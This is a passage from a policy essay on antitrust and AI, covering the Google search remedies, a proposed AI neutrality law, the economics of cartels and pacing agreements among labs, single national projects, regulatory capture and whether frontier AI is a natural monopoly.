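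American merger law has little room for that consideration. The Supreme Court held in 1963, in a case about two Philadelphia banks, that a merger which substantially lessens competition is illegal even if it would bring wider social or economic benefits. Two labs that wanted to merge to slow down would therefore have to show that the merger would not harm competition.

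## Rules on conduct compared with break-ups

A court or legislature can restrict what a company does instead of splitting it up, which antitrust lawyers call a conduct remedy. The oldest type is a duty to treat similar customers alike. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) notes that English courts have applied this duty to innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century. A lab under the same duty would have to offer its model to competing start-ups at the same price, speed and reliability, even if it sold a rival product.

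An interoperability duty requires different companies' products to work together so that, for example, a business can replace one lab's model with another's without rewriting its software. A ban on exclusive contracts would stop a cloud company from requiring a lab to rent computers only from it. Data-sharing rules make a dominant firm give rivals some of the data its dominance let it collect. Firewalls between business units stop staff who serve a customer from passing its secrets to colleagues who compete with it. A firewall inside a cloud company would address the FTC staff's worry that cloud companies can see their partner labs' technical information.

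### A neutrality rule for AI models

Ramzanali and Rajan, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, want Congress to apply several of these rules to any company that sells access to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can build products on. They compare the idea to net neutrality, the principle that broadband providers should not favour some websites over others.

The main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that used a version of Anthropic's Claude by default. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Within a month, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would cut off direct access to Claude models. A spokesperson said Anthropic was saving capacity for lasting partnerships, and Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold a competing tool, Claude Code. Some frustrated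 users left Windsurf, and OpenAI never completed the purchase.

The sample bill in the proposal would have prevented this. It bans "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination in price, speed, reliability and access to new versions, including discrimination in favour of a lab's own products or companies it has invested in. A lab could still charge more for faster service, but it could not favour its affiliates when computing power is scarce, charge customers for switching to another model, or use customers' private business information to compete with them. The lab would also have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service.

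Ramzanali and Rajan's draft bill is broader than their argument for it. They are worried about gatekeepers, but the bill sets no minimum company size, so it would also bind a new lab with few customers. Its ban on bundling a model with any product the model does not need might even apply to an office suite with a built-in AI assistant.

In May 2026, Ramzanali and Wheeler made the case to a wider audience in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. They argue that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google control infrastructure that start-ups cannot do without, as railways and telephone companies once did. They add that the EU's Digital Markets Act already contains suitable rules, but that the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

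It is less clear that any lab has the power that railways had. According to figures that Ramzanali and Rajan cite, OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose to 40 per cent. They reply that a lab which leads for only a few months can still do lasting damage. This is plausible for a start-up that depends on one model, but their direct evidence of labs abusing this power is limited to the Windsurf case and a later one in which Anthropic restricted xAI's use of Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Windsurf now offers more than 20 models.

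### What happened in the Google search case

*United States v. Google* shows how an American court responded when the government asked for both conduct rules and a break-up. The Justice Department and 11 states sued on 20 October 2020, alleging that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in search through exclusive deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta held a trial in late 2023 and ruled against Google on 5 August 2024.

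The government's first full proposal, in November 2024, would have made Google sell its Chrome browser and its investments in AI companies. One of those companies objected that a forced sale would lower its value and strengthen its "much larger rivals", according to JD Supra's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments*. The company was almost certainly Anthropic, whose attempt to join the case is reported in MLex's *Anthropic intervention bid in US DOJ's Google search case 'moot,' agency says* (2025). On 7 March 2025 the government dropped the demand that Google sell its AI investments and asked for advance notice of future ones instead. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) explains that banning such investments could "cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space".

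Mehta ruled on the remedies on 2 September 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

| What the government wanted | What the judge decided |
|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome | Refused |
| Sale of Android if competition had not recovered after five years | Refused |
| Ban on paying for default placement | Refused, but deals may not be exclusive and partners can reconsider every year |
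| Sharing of search data with rivals | Granted in a narrower form, without advertising data |
| Supply of search results and advertisements to rivals | Granted, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Advance notice of investments | Refused |
| Ban on favouring Google's own products | Refused |
| General bans on retaliation and evasion | Refused |
| Technical committee to help with enforcement | Granted |
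| Order lasting up to ten years | Six years |

Generative AI changed the case between the two hearings. No witness in 2023 described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness in 2025 did. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. Mehta therefore extended the order to AI. The order bars Google from making exclusive deals for its Gemini app and lets companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic apply for Google's search data.

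The rise of AI also made Mehta cautious. He wrote that the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", and he called for humility. But he did not accept that AI had already restored competition, because Microsoft had added AI to its Bing search engine and, as far as he knew, had not gained any market share.

The judge's reasons for leaving Chrome with Google had more to do with the law. American courts need clearer proof that illegal conduct produced a monopoly to break up a company than to restrict its conduct, and Google had also succeeded by making a better product. Chrome depends heavily on Google's systems, and more than 80 per cent of its users live outside the United States. The government's own expert expected a sale of Chrome to shift only about 7 per cent of the market to rivals.

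Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the whole verdict, and MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its argument that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

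### Were the remedies too mild?

D'Agostino argues in *Antitrust and Tech Giants* that they were, and that Congress should revive structural separation because the government has not won a break-up in court since AT&T in 1982. The states that sued Google argue more narrowly that, without a ban on paying for default status, the company remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

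Mehta answered that banning the payments would hurt the companies that receive them, in some cases with "crippling" effects. He offered to reconsider if competition did not recover, though MLex points out that this could take years. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* defends the ruling, arguing that AI disrupted search faster than any judge could act.

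That defence is stronger for Chrome than for the payments. Chatbots became competitors without a court's help, but Google can outbid most of them for a place on a phone. Although the ban on exclusive deals lets phone makers install rival chatbots too, Google can still pay for the most prominent position.

A federal judge in Virginia also refused to break up Google's advertising technology business, and instead ordered the company to open up the technology. The federal agencies have now lost all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

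### How the two kinds of remedy compare

| | Conduct rules | Break-up |
|---|---|---|
| Speed once ordered | Weeks or months for simple rules | Often years |
| What the regulator must know | How the company treats its customers, day by day | Where to divide the company and what each part needs |
| Supervision | Lasts as long as the rules | Heavy at first, then lighter |
| Reversibility | A court can change or end the order | Very hard to undo |
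| Evasion | Easier, because the motive remains | Harder, unless contracts tie the parts together again |
| Effect on racing | Usually adds no lab, and may reduce the prize for winning | May add a lab |

Conduct rules are faster to carry out than break-ups, but not necessarily faster to win in court. The Google case took nearly five years even though the judge did not order a break-up. The threat of a ruling can change a company's conduct sooner. Weeks before the 2025 hearing, Google waived contract terms that had limited how three Android partners could promote rival AI assistants. A neutrality law would also save time, because the government would not have to prove a monopoly first.

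The main weakness of conduct rules is that a company can still profit from breaking them. Suppose a lab earns $30 a year from each user of an independent coding tool that runs on its model, and $100 from each user of its own tool. If it slows the independent tool enough that a million users switch to its own, it gains $70 million a year. If the chance of getting caught is one in five, the fine would have to exceed $350 million to make this unprofitable on average. If a court had separated the lab from its coding tool, the lab would have no such gain, and would lose money if the users moved to a tool that ran on another model.

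Secret slowdowns are also hard to prove because an AI service can slow down for innocent reasons, such as a surge in demand. Firewalls are even harder to check because a regulator would need to know what engineers tell one another. The same few people at a lab may both help customers and design the lab's own products.

A court also cannot close every gap with a general ban on evasion, because federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. Mehta rejected the government's broad wording for this reason. Precise rules are enforceable, but a company's lawyers can see from them exactly what remains legal. Disputes over what the rules mean can also continue long after the ruling. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* describes Google's complaint that enforcers are demanding measures beyond those in the order.

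A break-up removes more of the motive than conduct rules do, but mistakes are harder to undo. If Mehta had ordered a sale of Chrome and the browser had become slower or less secure, he could not easily have reversed the sale. Courts can try conduct rules first and go further if they fail. In 1968 the Supreme Court told a trial judge to consider stronger measures against United Shoe Machinery because competition had not returned ten years after the original judgment. Ten years would be far too long in AI, so a court would need to set much earlier review dates.

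Conduct rules could slow a race if they made winning less valuable. Suppose a third of the prize in Gan's three-lab model comes from taking over the markets for applications, and a neutrality rule removes that third. A lab would then accept a month's delay if it removed a hazard of at least 6.8 per cent, down from 8.3 per cent without the rule. Removing one of the three labs would lower this threshold further, but a neutrality rule does not require anyone to close or sell a lab.

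Access duties could also make a race closer. Rivals with guaranteed access to the leading AI model could use its answers to train their own models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, when competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader takes more risks if the runner-up is close behind. A ban on exclusive contracts might also help a lab rent more computers and move faster. The effect on racing therefore depends on the rule, and nobody has measured it.

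### When a lab has a safety reason to refuse

A duty to serve customers can conflict with a lab's wish to withhold a dangerous ability or cut off a risky customer. American antitrust law seldom creates this conflict today, because companies can generally choose whom they supply. Even in the search case, Mehta found that Google had no duty to treat its rival Microsoft equally in a tool for managing advertisements. The conflict would become common if Congress passed a neutrality law.

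Under the Vanderbilt bill, a lab could probably withhold a dangerous model from everyone, since it would be treating all customers alike. Problems would arise if it gave the model to selected customers first, as the executive order of June 2026 encourages. The lab could easily defend giving a power company early access. But if it also used the model in its own security product while refusing it to competing security firms, those firms would have a good claim of discrimination.

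The bill lets labs protect against "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", prevent or respond to security incidents, and refuse companies that foreign adversaries control. These exceptions clearly allow refusing a customer trying to build a cyberweapon, but they may not allow refusing an honest but careless one, such as a biology start-up that will not check who its users are. The lab could argue that its refusal was reasonable, but it might have to do so in court. A better exception would name the most severe dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI agents, and would not require proof of bad intent.

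The Google judgment contains a working model for safety conditions. To receive Google's data, a rival must meet security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to national security. The government enforces these conditions with advice from the technical committee, so Google cannot declare a competitor unsafe on its own. Google persuaded Mehta to make rivals requalify every year, because an audit might discover misuse only after the harm was done (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 5 December 2025).

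Approving every customer in advance would be too slow for a lab that serves thousands of businesses. A lab could instead publish its safety criteria, refuse a customer who fails them, and send its evidence to a regulator for a decision within, say, two weeks. The EU's Digital Markets Act already has a similar test for phones and computers. A gatekeeper may restrict outside apps to protect its operating system, but only with measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and that it can justify.

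A dominant lab could still abuse the exception. If it wanted to hurt a company like Windsurf, it could cite a security concern instead of the company's links to a rival, and claim that the evidence was too sensitive to share. It could also demand a monitoring system that only its own products have. Even if a regulator later overturned the refusal, it might still have hurt the company, because users would already have left.

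The most useful check would be whether the lab applies the same criteria to its own products. If the lab's coding tool has the ability that it calls too dangerous for a competitor's tool, the lab should have to explain the difference in treatment. Independent test results would help, since they could show whether the danger comes from the model, the customer's safeguards or neither. A lab that invented a danger should also have to compensate the customer.

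Very large penalties, however, could make labs hesitate to cut off someone dangerous. Mistakenly leaving a terrorist with access may kill thousands of people, which is far worse than bankrupting a start-up by mistakenly cutting it off. It makes sense to let a refusal take effect immediately and review it afterwards when the danger is of the gravest kind, but the lab can wait for approval when its concern is an ordinary one about quality or reputation.

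### Could an antitrust order require safety work?

An American court probably could not order a lab to test its models for biological dangers just because the lab had broken antitrust law, since a remedy has to fit the violation. Mehta refused to make Google report its investments, pay for a public education campaign or give publishers more control over their content, partly because none of these measures matched what Google had done wrong. A general duty to develop AI responsibly would fail for the same reason, and because it is too vague. A detailed list of tests would be clear enough but would still have little to do with the violation.

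A court has more freedom to require safeguards when its remedy creates a danger. If it ordered a lab to open its model to competitors, it could require those competitors to keep safeguards against misuse. If it split a lab, it could require both halves to protect their copies of the weights. Mehta did something similar when he required the technical committee to include expertise in data privacy and security, because his order would send sensitive data to other companies.

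A settlement can go further than a judgment after trial, although the Supreme Court has held that its terms must stay within the general scope of the case. A lab might accept regular outside testing to avoid a break-up, if a judge found a sufficient link to the complaint. But the duty would last only as long as the settlement, and antitrust officials would need safety experts to enforce it. It would also bind only the company the government sued, so a careful market leader might have to test its models while a reckless smaller rival did not. Only a law covering every frontier developer would avoid that problem.

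## Whether fewer companies make safety rules easier to enforce

A law that covers every frontier developer still needs enforcement, and some people who worry about AI risk would accept a more concentrated industry to make that easier. A regulator would have fewer sites to inspect and richer companies to punish. A handful of labs might also keep an agreement that thirty would break, and there would be fewer chances for one careless lab to act alone.

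### Inspecting and punishing a few large companies

Frontier training is hard to hide because it requires huge data centres and scarce chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, therefore expects that regulators could focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies. By Belfield's count, each sensitive item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Auditors could do some checks remotely. In one scheme, they send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not return a solution in time may be in use for an undeclared training run.

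Belfield concedes that the argument would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made such data centres unnecessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions early experiments with decentralised training. Merging companies does not by itself reduce the number of site visits, since one company with forty data centres needs as many as four companies with ten each. The regulator mainly saves time on learning how each company works.

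The government also has fewer negotiations to conduct when the industry has fewer companies. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US government early versions of their models to test, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Agreements with just three companies covered a large part of the industry, but the government still needed their consent.

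Large companies have more to lose. If a court fines a lab worth $200 million $1 billion, the lab goes bankrupt and its owners lose only $200 million, so the other $800 million adds no deterrence. A lab worth $1 trillion would pay in full, but a fine of 0.1 per cent of its value might have little effect on it. Suspending its model would hurt more, but that threat becomes less believable as more customers depend on the model. If most hospitals and banks used it, a regulator would be as reluctant to switch it off over a suspected fault as governments have been to let the largest banks fail.

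Part of the argument about careless labs is that the more labs there are, the more likely it is that at least one will ignore a warning. Suppose each lab independently has a 10 per cent chance of ignoring a warning that should make it stop. The chance that at least one ignores it is then 96 per cent with thirty labs, 27 per cent with three and 10 per cent with one.

A lone lab, however, has no competitors to catch its mistakes. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that fewer projects leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose malpractice. Suppose, for illustration, that scrutiny by rivals cut each lab's chance of a disastrous mistake from 10 to 3 per cent. Three labs would together have a 9 per cent chance of at least one such mistake, slightly less than the lone lab, but thirty labs would have a 60 per cent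 chance. These figures give a strong reason to avoid having thirty labs, but not to cut the number to one.

### How many labs can keep an agreement

Economists developed a standard way to work out how many companies can cooperate in order to study cartels. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi et al., 2003) starts with identical companies that sell the same product and could all profit from keeping its price high. Suppose n companies share a profit of 1 in each period. A company that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period, but cooperation then ends and no company makes a profit again.

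Let δ, the discount factor, be how much a company values a dollar of profit next period compared with a dollar now. Sticking to the agreement is worth 1/n now, δ/n next period, δ²/n in the period after that, and so on, which adds up to 1/(n(1 − δ)). Cheating is worth 1. The agreement therefore holds only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

This threshold is 0.50 for two companies, 0.67 for three and 0.80 for five. Each extra company makes cheating more tempting, because every member gets a smaller share of the joint profit and can take more from the others.

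In an agreement among labs to slow down, a slow pace takes the place of the high price, and secretly speeding up takes the place of undercutting. (Antitrust law might forbid the agreement, which is a separate problem.) Taken literally, the thresholds are easy to meet. Five companies can cooperate as long as the interest rate is below 25 per cent per period, and if a period is a month, almost any company meets that condition. The number of labs starts to matter when something else makes the agreement harder to sustain. The table applies Ivaldi and colleagues' formulas for several such factors, extended where necessary from two companies to more.

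| Situation | Two companies | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Rivals take six periods to react to cheating | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| An outsider undercuts the group in half of all periods | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| In each period, a 20% chance of a breakthrough that wipes out the other companies | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| The market grows by 20% each period | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

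A threshold of 1.00 means that no company is patient enough to keep the agreement, so with frequent breakthroughs two labs might keep an agreement that five never could. Frontier AI has frequent breakthroughs, labs outside the agreement and hidden research, all of which make agreements fragile. Its fast growth helps sustain them, because a lab that cheats gives up larger profits later. But Ivaldi and colleagues add that growth also tends to attract new competitors, which makes agreements harder to keep.

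Labs also differ in size, which matters because a company with a share s of the profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s to keep to an agreement. An agreement between a lab with 80 per cent of the market and one with 20 per cent is as hard to keep as one among five equal labs, because the smaller lab needs a discount factor of at least 0.8, as each of the five would. A merger that leaves one large lab and one small rival may therefore not make cooperation easier.

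Other assumptions fit AI poorly too. A lab that sped up in secret would not have enough chips to serve every customer at once, so the example exaggerates the gain from cheating. It may also exaggerate the punishment, because a return to normal competition would do little harm to a lab that has already pulled far ahead. The formula shows which agreements could last, but Ivaldi and colleagues caution that theory does not predict whether companies will reach one. Above all, members of a price cartel gain only money from each other's restraint, while labs might also avoid a catastrophe that would ruin them all.

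### Two labs that share the risk of disaster

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, dated 24 September 2026, focuses on that shared danger. Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh asked when two labs that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

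In the model, each lab can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's readiness, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both labs stay at or below the threshold. Once the leader goes above it, a disaster could permanently end both labs' profits. Pacing means both labs advance with the threshold, at speed g.

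A lab's profit rises at rate α as its own capability grows and falls at a smaller rate, β, as its rival's capability grows. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, λ. This is the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the threshold would cause the same loss as it does under the model's changing risk.

| Effective hazard | What two labs level with the safety threshold do |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, and permanent pacing cannot last |
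| λ between the two limits | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| λ above (1 − g)α | They can pace, and racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that the labs get when they both race instead of both slowing down. If the danger is smaller than that, each lab does better in the race, so they have nothing to agree on. The upper limit is the extra growth that a lab gets from its own speed when its rival is racing. If the danger is greater than that, a lab gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

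When λ is between the two limits, both labs would prefer that they both pace, but neither wants to pace alone. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.9, a lab in Fudenberg and Koh's example that has a small lead, slows until its rival catches up and then races again ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced throughout. Yet by their formulas, two labs that are level would each be 16 per cent better off if both paced permanently.

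The threat of a permanent race can keep both labs pacing, as a regulator would. Each lab paces as long as the other always has, and races forever after any breach. Faster safety research also helps, because the labs then give up less by pacing. With g at 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But if the labs are already too far above the threshold, they race even under the pacing strategy, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

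Hidden capabilities weaken the threat. If a lab learns about its rival's models only after a delay of L, the rival can race secretly and build a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone responds. Pacing fails at a low hazard whatever the delay, can survive any delay at a high hazard, and in between lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the same values, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk above the threshold, the maximum delay that pacing can survive is about seven times as long when λ is 0.9 as when it is 0.6.

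Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside labs, who could report on models before release, would shorten the delay. This is a good argument for testing unreleased models, however many labs there are. Their theoretical model has only two labs, so it cannot show whether two cooperate better than five. They also assume that both labs agree on the danger. A lab that thinks the danger is low will want to race, and a larger industry is more likely to contain such a lab.

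### A single national or allied project

Some proposals would avoid the need for an agreement among labs by putting all frontier development in one organisation. Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of democratic allies and the leading AI companies, which would be partly modelled on the F-35 fighter jet programme. It would start with one jointly funded data centre and one frontier model. If that went well, governments could bring in the remaining private and national projects without banning any of them. Chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively, so other companies would have to train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. Frontier development would shrink from "perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

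Relying on judgement rather than measurement, Belfield ranks this partnership above both private labs and a purely American government project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile races and resistance to misuse. The national project ranks first on security, and private labs rank first on feasibility, where the partnership ranks last.

The partnership's safety advantage depends on a clear lead, which would reduce the pressure to hurry, and on several governments and companies taking part in decisions. But Belfield expects the American government to make the final decisions, with allies free to object or leave. That freedom provides a check on American power, but a weak one if the allies cannot get frontier AI elsewhere.

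Belfield also argued that training might become too expensive for companies, making a state effort necessary. That looks less likely given the size of Anthropic's purchase commitments. The paper acknowledges other drawbacks of a single project, including more bureaucracy, less variety in how people build AI, and more concentrated power.

Forethought compared one Western project with several and concluded that it was "very unclear" which would be better. It tentatively guessed that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It expected a single project to reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can compete and governments could also restrain separate companies. A single project would also lose the benefits of rivalry, such as labs examining each other's systems and publishing safety research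 to look more responsible.

Combining Western AI projects into one could ease or worsen a race with China. Pooling all Western chips might give the United States a longer lead and therefore more time to pause later. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to stop. The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would also attract more determined spies. A very large project might also have so many buildings and employees that it would be easier to attack than several smaller ones.

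Forethought thinks that designing a project well matters more than whether there is one project or several. One of its suggestions is to keep labs separate but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a significantly more capable model. This seems a better way to get most of the enforcement benefit, because a single body could refuse a dangerous training run without owning every lab. In 2026 Forethought followed up with *The International AGI Project Series*, about a project run jointly by governments, but said most of the series belonged to a line of research it did not plan to continue.

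### When the regulator depends on the companies

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A concentrated industry may be more prone to it, partly because each company gets a larger share of the benefits of lobbying. If a safety rule costs the industry $1 billion a year, a company that has the market to itself would save the full $1 billion by defeating it. With twenty equal companies, each would save $50 million and could hope that the others would pay for the lobbying. Having only three labs makes it easier for them to keep a safety agreement, but for the same reason it also makes it easier for them to stay united against a strict rule.

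Having fewer companies also leaves a regulator with less information. A regulator of five labs can compare them. If four run a test in a week, it has reason to doubt a fifth that says the test takes three months. With only one lab, the regulator must rely on what the lab says and what it can find out for itself. It may also have to hire from the lab, since few other people would understand the technology. In the aircraft industry, which is dominated by two manufacturers, this dependence has gone as far as regulators delegating certification to Boeing's own employees.

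Forethought also argues that if there were fewer projects, they would become more closely entangled with the government. The president, for example, can pay much more attention to one project than to ten. Closer attention could improve supervision, but it could also give officials a stake in the project's success.

American oversight in late 2026 already relies heavily on cooperation. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders he chose in early October, has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Officials who cannot compel a company to act need to stay on good terms with it. Fudenberg and Koh recount warnings from critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture investor Ben Horowitz, that government intervention in AI could mainly protect established companies. Nobody has shown that AI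 companies have already captured their regulators, and a regulator with too few staff to watch thirty labs could fail just as badly as a captured one.

### One fault in many places

When many organisations depend on the same model, a flaw that inspectors miss affects all of them. By late 2025, three companies held an estimated 88 per cent of the market for giving businesses direct access to language models, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which compares this concentration to relying on a single crop.

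Suppose each model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw that inspectors miss. If everyone uses one model, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone is affected. If users are split equally among five models with independent flaws, the chance that at least one model is flawed rises to 41 per cent, but the chance that all five are flawed is only 0.001 per cent. On average, 10 per cent of users are affected in both cases.

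Which industry is safer therefore depends on the danger. Fewer models are better if a single flawed one could cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control, but more are better if the worst outcome is all of them failing together, such as every bank's systems going down on the same day. The 41 per cent matters most in the first case. People who fear a runaway AI may therefore reasonably favour concentration more than people who run payment systems do.

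Five labs may give less protection than this arithmetic implies, because their models' flaws are not independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that AI agents may also make similar decisions at the same time and move financial markets faster than people would.

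There are few real cases to learn from. Amazon's online shop failed several times within a few days in March 2026, after the company had required most of its engineers to use its coding agent, Kiro. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports that internal documents linked the failures to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools were to blame. Amazon had also cut many corporate jobs, which could have contributed. An earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little research on predicting or preventing single points of failure in AI.

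Financial regulators have gone furthest in preparing for failures at shared suppliers. Britain has a regime for "critical third parties", outside suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) explains that the regime arose from concern about dependence on a few cloud companies, and that British authorities now see the same problem with AI models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* predicted that Britain would bring major AI providers into the regime by the end of 2026. It also reports that a parliamentary committee had recommended AI-specific stress tests by the same date. Such tests could examine how a shared model's failure would affect a whole group of banks, which an evaluation of the model alone would not reveal.

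### Cautious suppliers and integrated companies

AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that AI would be easiest to slow if each layer of the industry had few companies and no company operated in several layers. It imagines five monopolies, one each for making processors, writing operating systems, collecting data, training basic models and refining them. Any of the five could slow the others by refusing to cooperate, because its customers would have no competitor to turn to. A company that did all five jobs would not need any other company's cooperation.

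If each of the five companies independently had a 30 per cent chance of acting on a serious warning, the chance that at least one would act would be 83 per cent. A single integrated company that was equally cautious would have only a 30 per cent chance of acting. AI Impacts does not expect that one company's refusal would stop development completely, since there are several ways to make progress. It also points out that antitrust law usually treats mergers between competitors as more suspect than mergers between a supplier and its customer. Someone who wanted to slow AI would want supplier-customer mergers treated as the more suspect kind.

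The chip layers, where ASML and Nvidia dominate, already somewhat fit this description. Even Google relies on outside manufacturers for its chips. But a supplier loses sales by refusing customers, and it often cannot see what they are training. A neutrality rule could also take away its right to refuse.

Control over chips can reach developers that a domestic merger would not. Chinese organisations made about half of the frontier models released in 2025, so combining every American lab would still leave many developers outside the rules. Companies can also move abroad to avoid strict rules. Belfield proposes that exporting countries sell advanced chips only to countries whose AI rules meet an international agency's standards. This would use the existing concentration among chip makers and would not require any labs to merge. It would do little about models whose weights are already public,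 because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, and anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep using it.

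## Whether breaking up companies would spread power

People who want to break up large AI companies often say it would spread power, but they can mean different kinds of power. A company has power over prices and access if it can overcharge customers or shut out competitors. It has political power if it can sway lawmakers and officials or influence what voters read. Whoever controls very capable AI systems might also be able to act by force or stealth, for instance by hacking an army's drones.

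Antitrust law deals mainly with prices and access. Some supporters of the Sherman Act also feared the trusts' political influence, but a court today would not break up a company because its lobbying was effective. A company could also attempt a coup without having a monopoly. A break-up might reduce a company's political influence or its ability to carry out a coup, but only as a side effect.

### The case that AI tends towards monopoly

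*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that high fixed costs keep newcomers out of the markets for chips, cloud computing and AI models. Once a lab has paid to train a model, answering one more question costs little, so the average cost of an answer falls as the lab gains customers. Switching cloud providers is also expensive, and some businesses have said that a 20 per cent discount would not persuade them to do it. The first popular product may then extend its lead, because it collects the newest user data, which improves the product and attracts more users.

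Narechania and Sitaraman list four kinds of harm: economic abuses, threats to national security, inequality and damage to democracy. One of their economic examples is Amazon, which built its own cloud database service on the work of an open-source project, MongoDB. They also cite an Andreessen Horowitz estimate that fifty software companies could add about $100 billion to their market value by running their own computers instead of renting them. On democracy, they worry that a few models could shape what people read and that rich companies could lobby against regulation.

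They prefer rules set in advance to lawsuits, partly because American courts have made many antitrust claims hard to win. Suppose a cloud company charges a lab $10 for the computing needed to run a service and sells its own version of the service for $9. The lab cannot compete, but in 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint against AT&T because AT&T had no duty to sell to its rivals. A company that accuses a rival of selling below cost must show that the rival could later recover its losses. Many possible plaintiffs also depend on the companies they would sue.

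Baer and Wheeler (2026) likewise argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets. The length of the Google search case supports their argument. But writing rules in advance requires a good guess about where monopolies will appear.

### Why cheap imitation may prevent one

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, think that Narechania and Sitaraman have guessed wrong about models. A natural monopoly exists when one firm can serve a whole market more cheaply than two, or

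C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the cost of production and the two firms' outputs, Q₁ and Q₂, add up to Q. Goldstein and Salib's rough figures for a leading lab in 2025 are $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to serve customers and more than $10 billion in revenue.

By the strict definition, those figures do describe a natural monopoly. One lab could serve the market for $6 billion, while two would spend $7 billion because each would have to train a model. But the waste is modest, and both labs could make money. If n equal labs shared $10 billion of revenue, each would earn, in billions of dollars,

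(10 − 5)/n − 1

so five could break even, provided competition did not push prices down. If training cost $2.5 billion, there would be room for only two. As Goldstein and Salib say, the cost of training matters only in relation to the size of the market.

Their figures probably understate that cost, because they count a single training run and leave out the research behind it. Anthropic, for example, spends far more on computing for research than on serving customers. A bigger market also gives each lab a reason to spend more on research, so demand can grow enormously without making room for another frontier lab.

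Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that imitation is cheap. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, which would reduce that cost to an eighth in two years. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4. By late 2024, DeepSeek had trained a better model for just over $5 million, not counting its earlier research.

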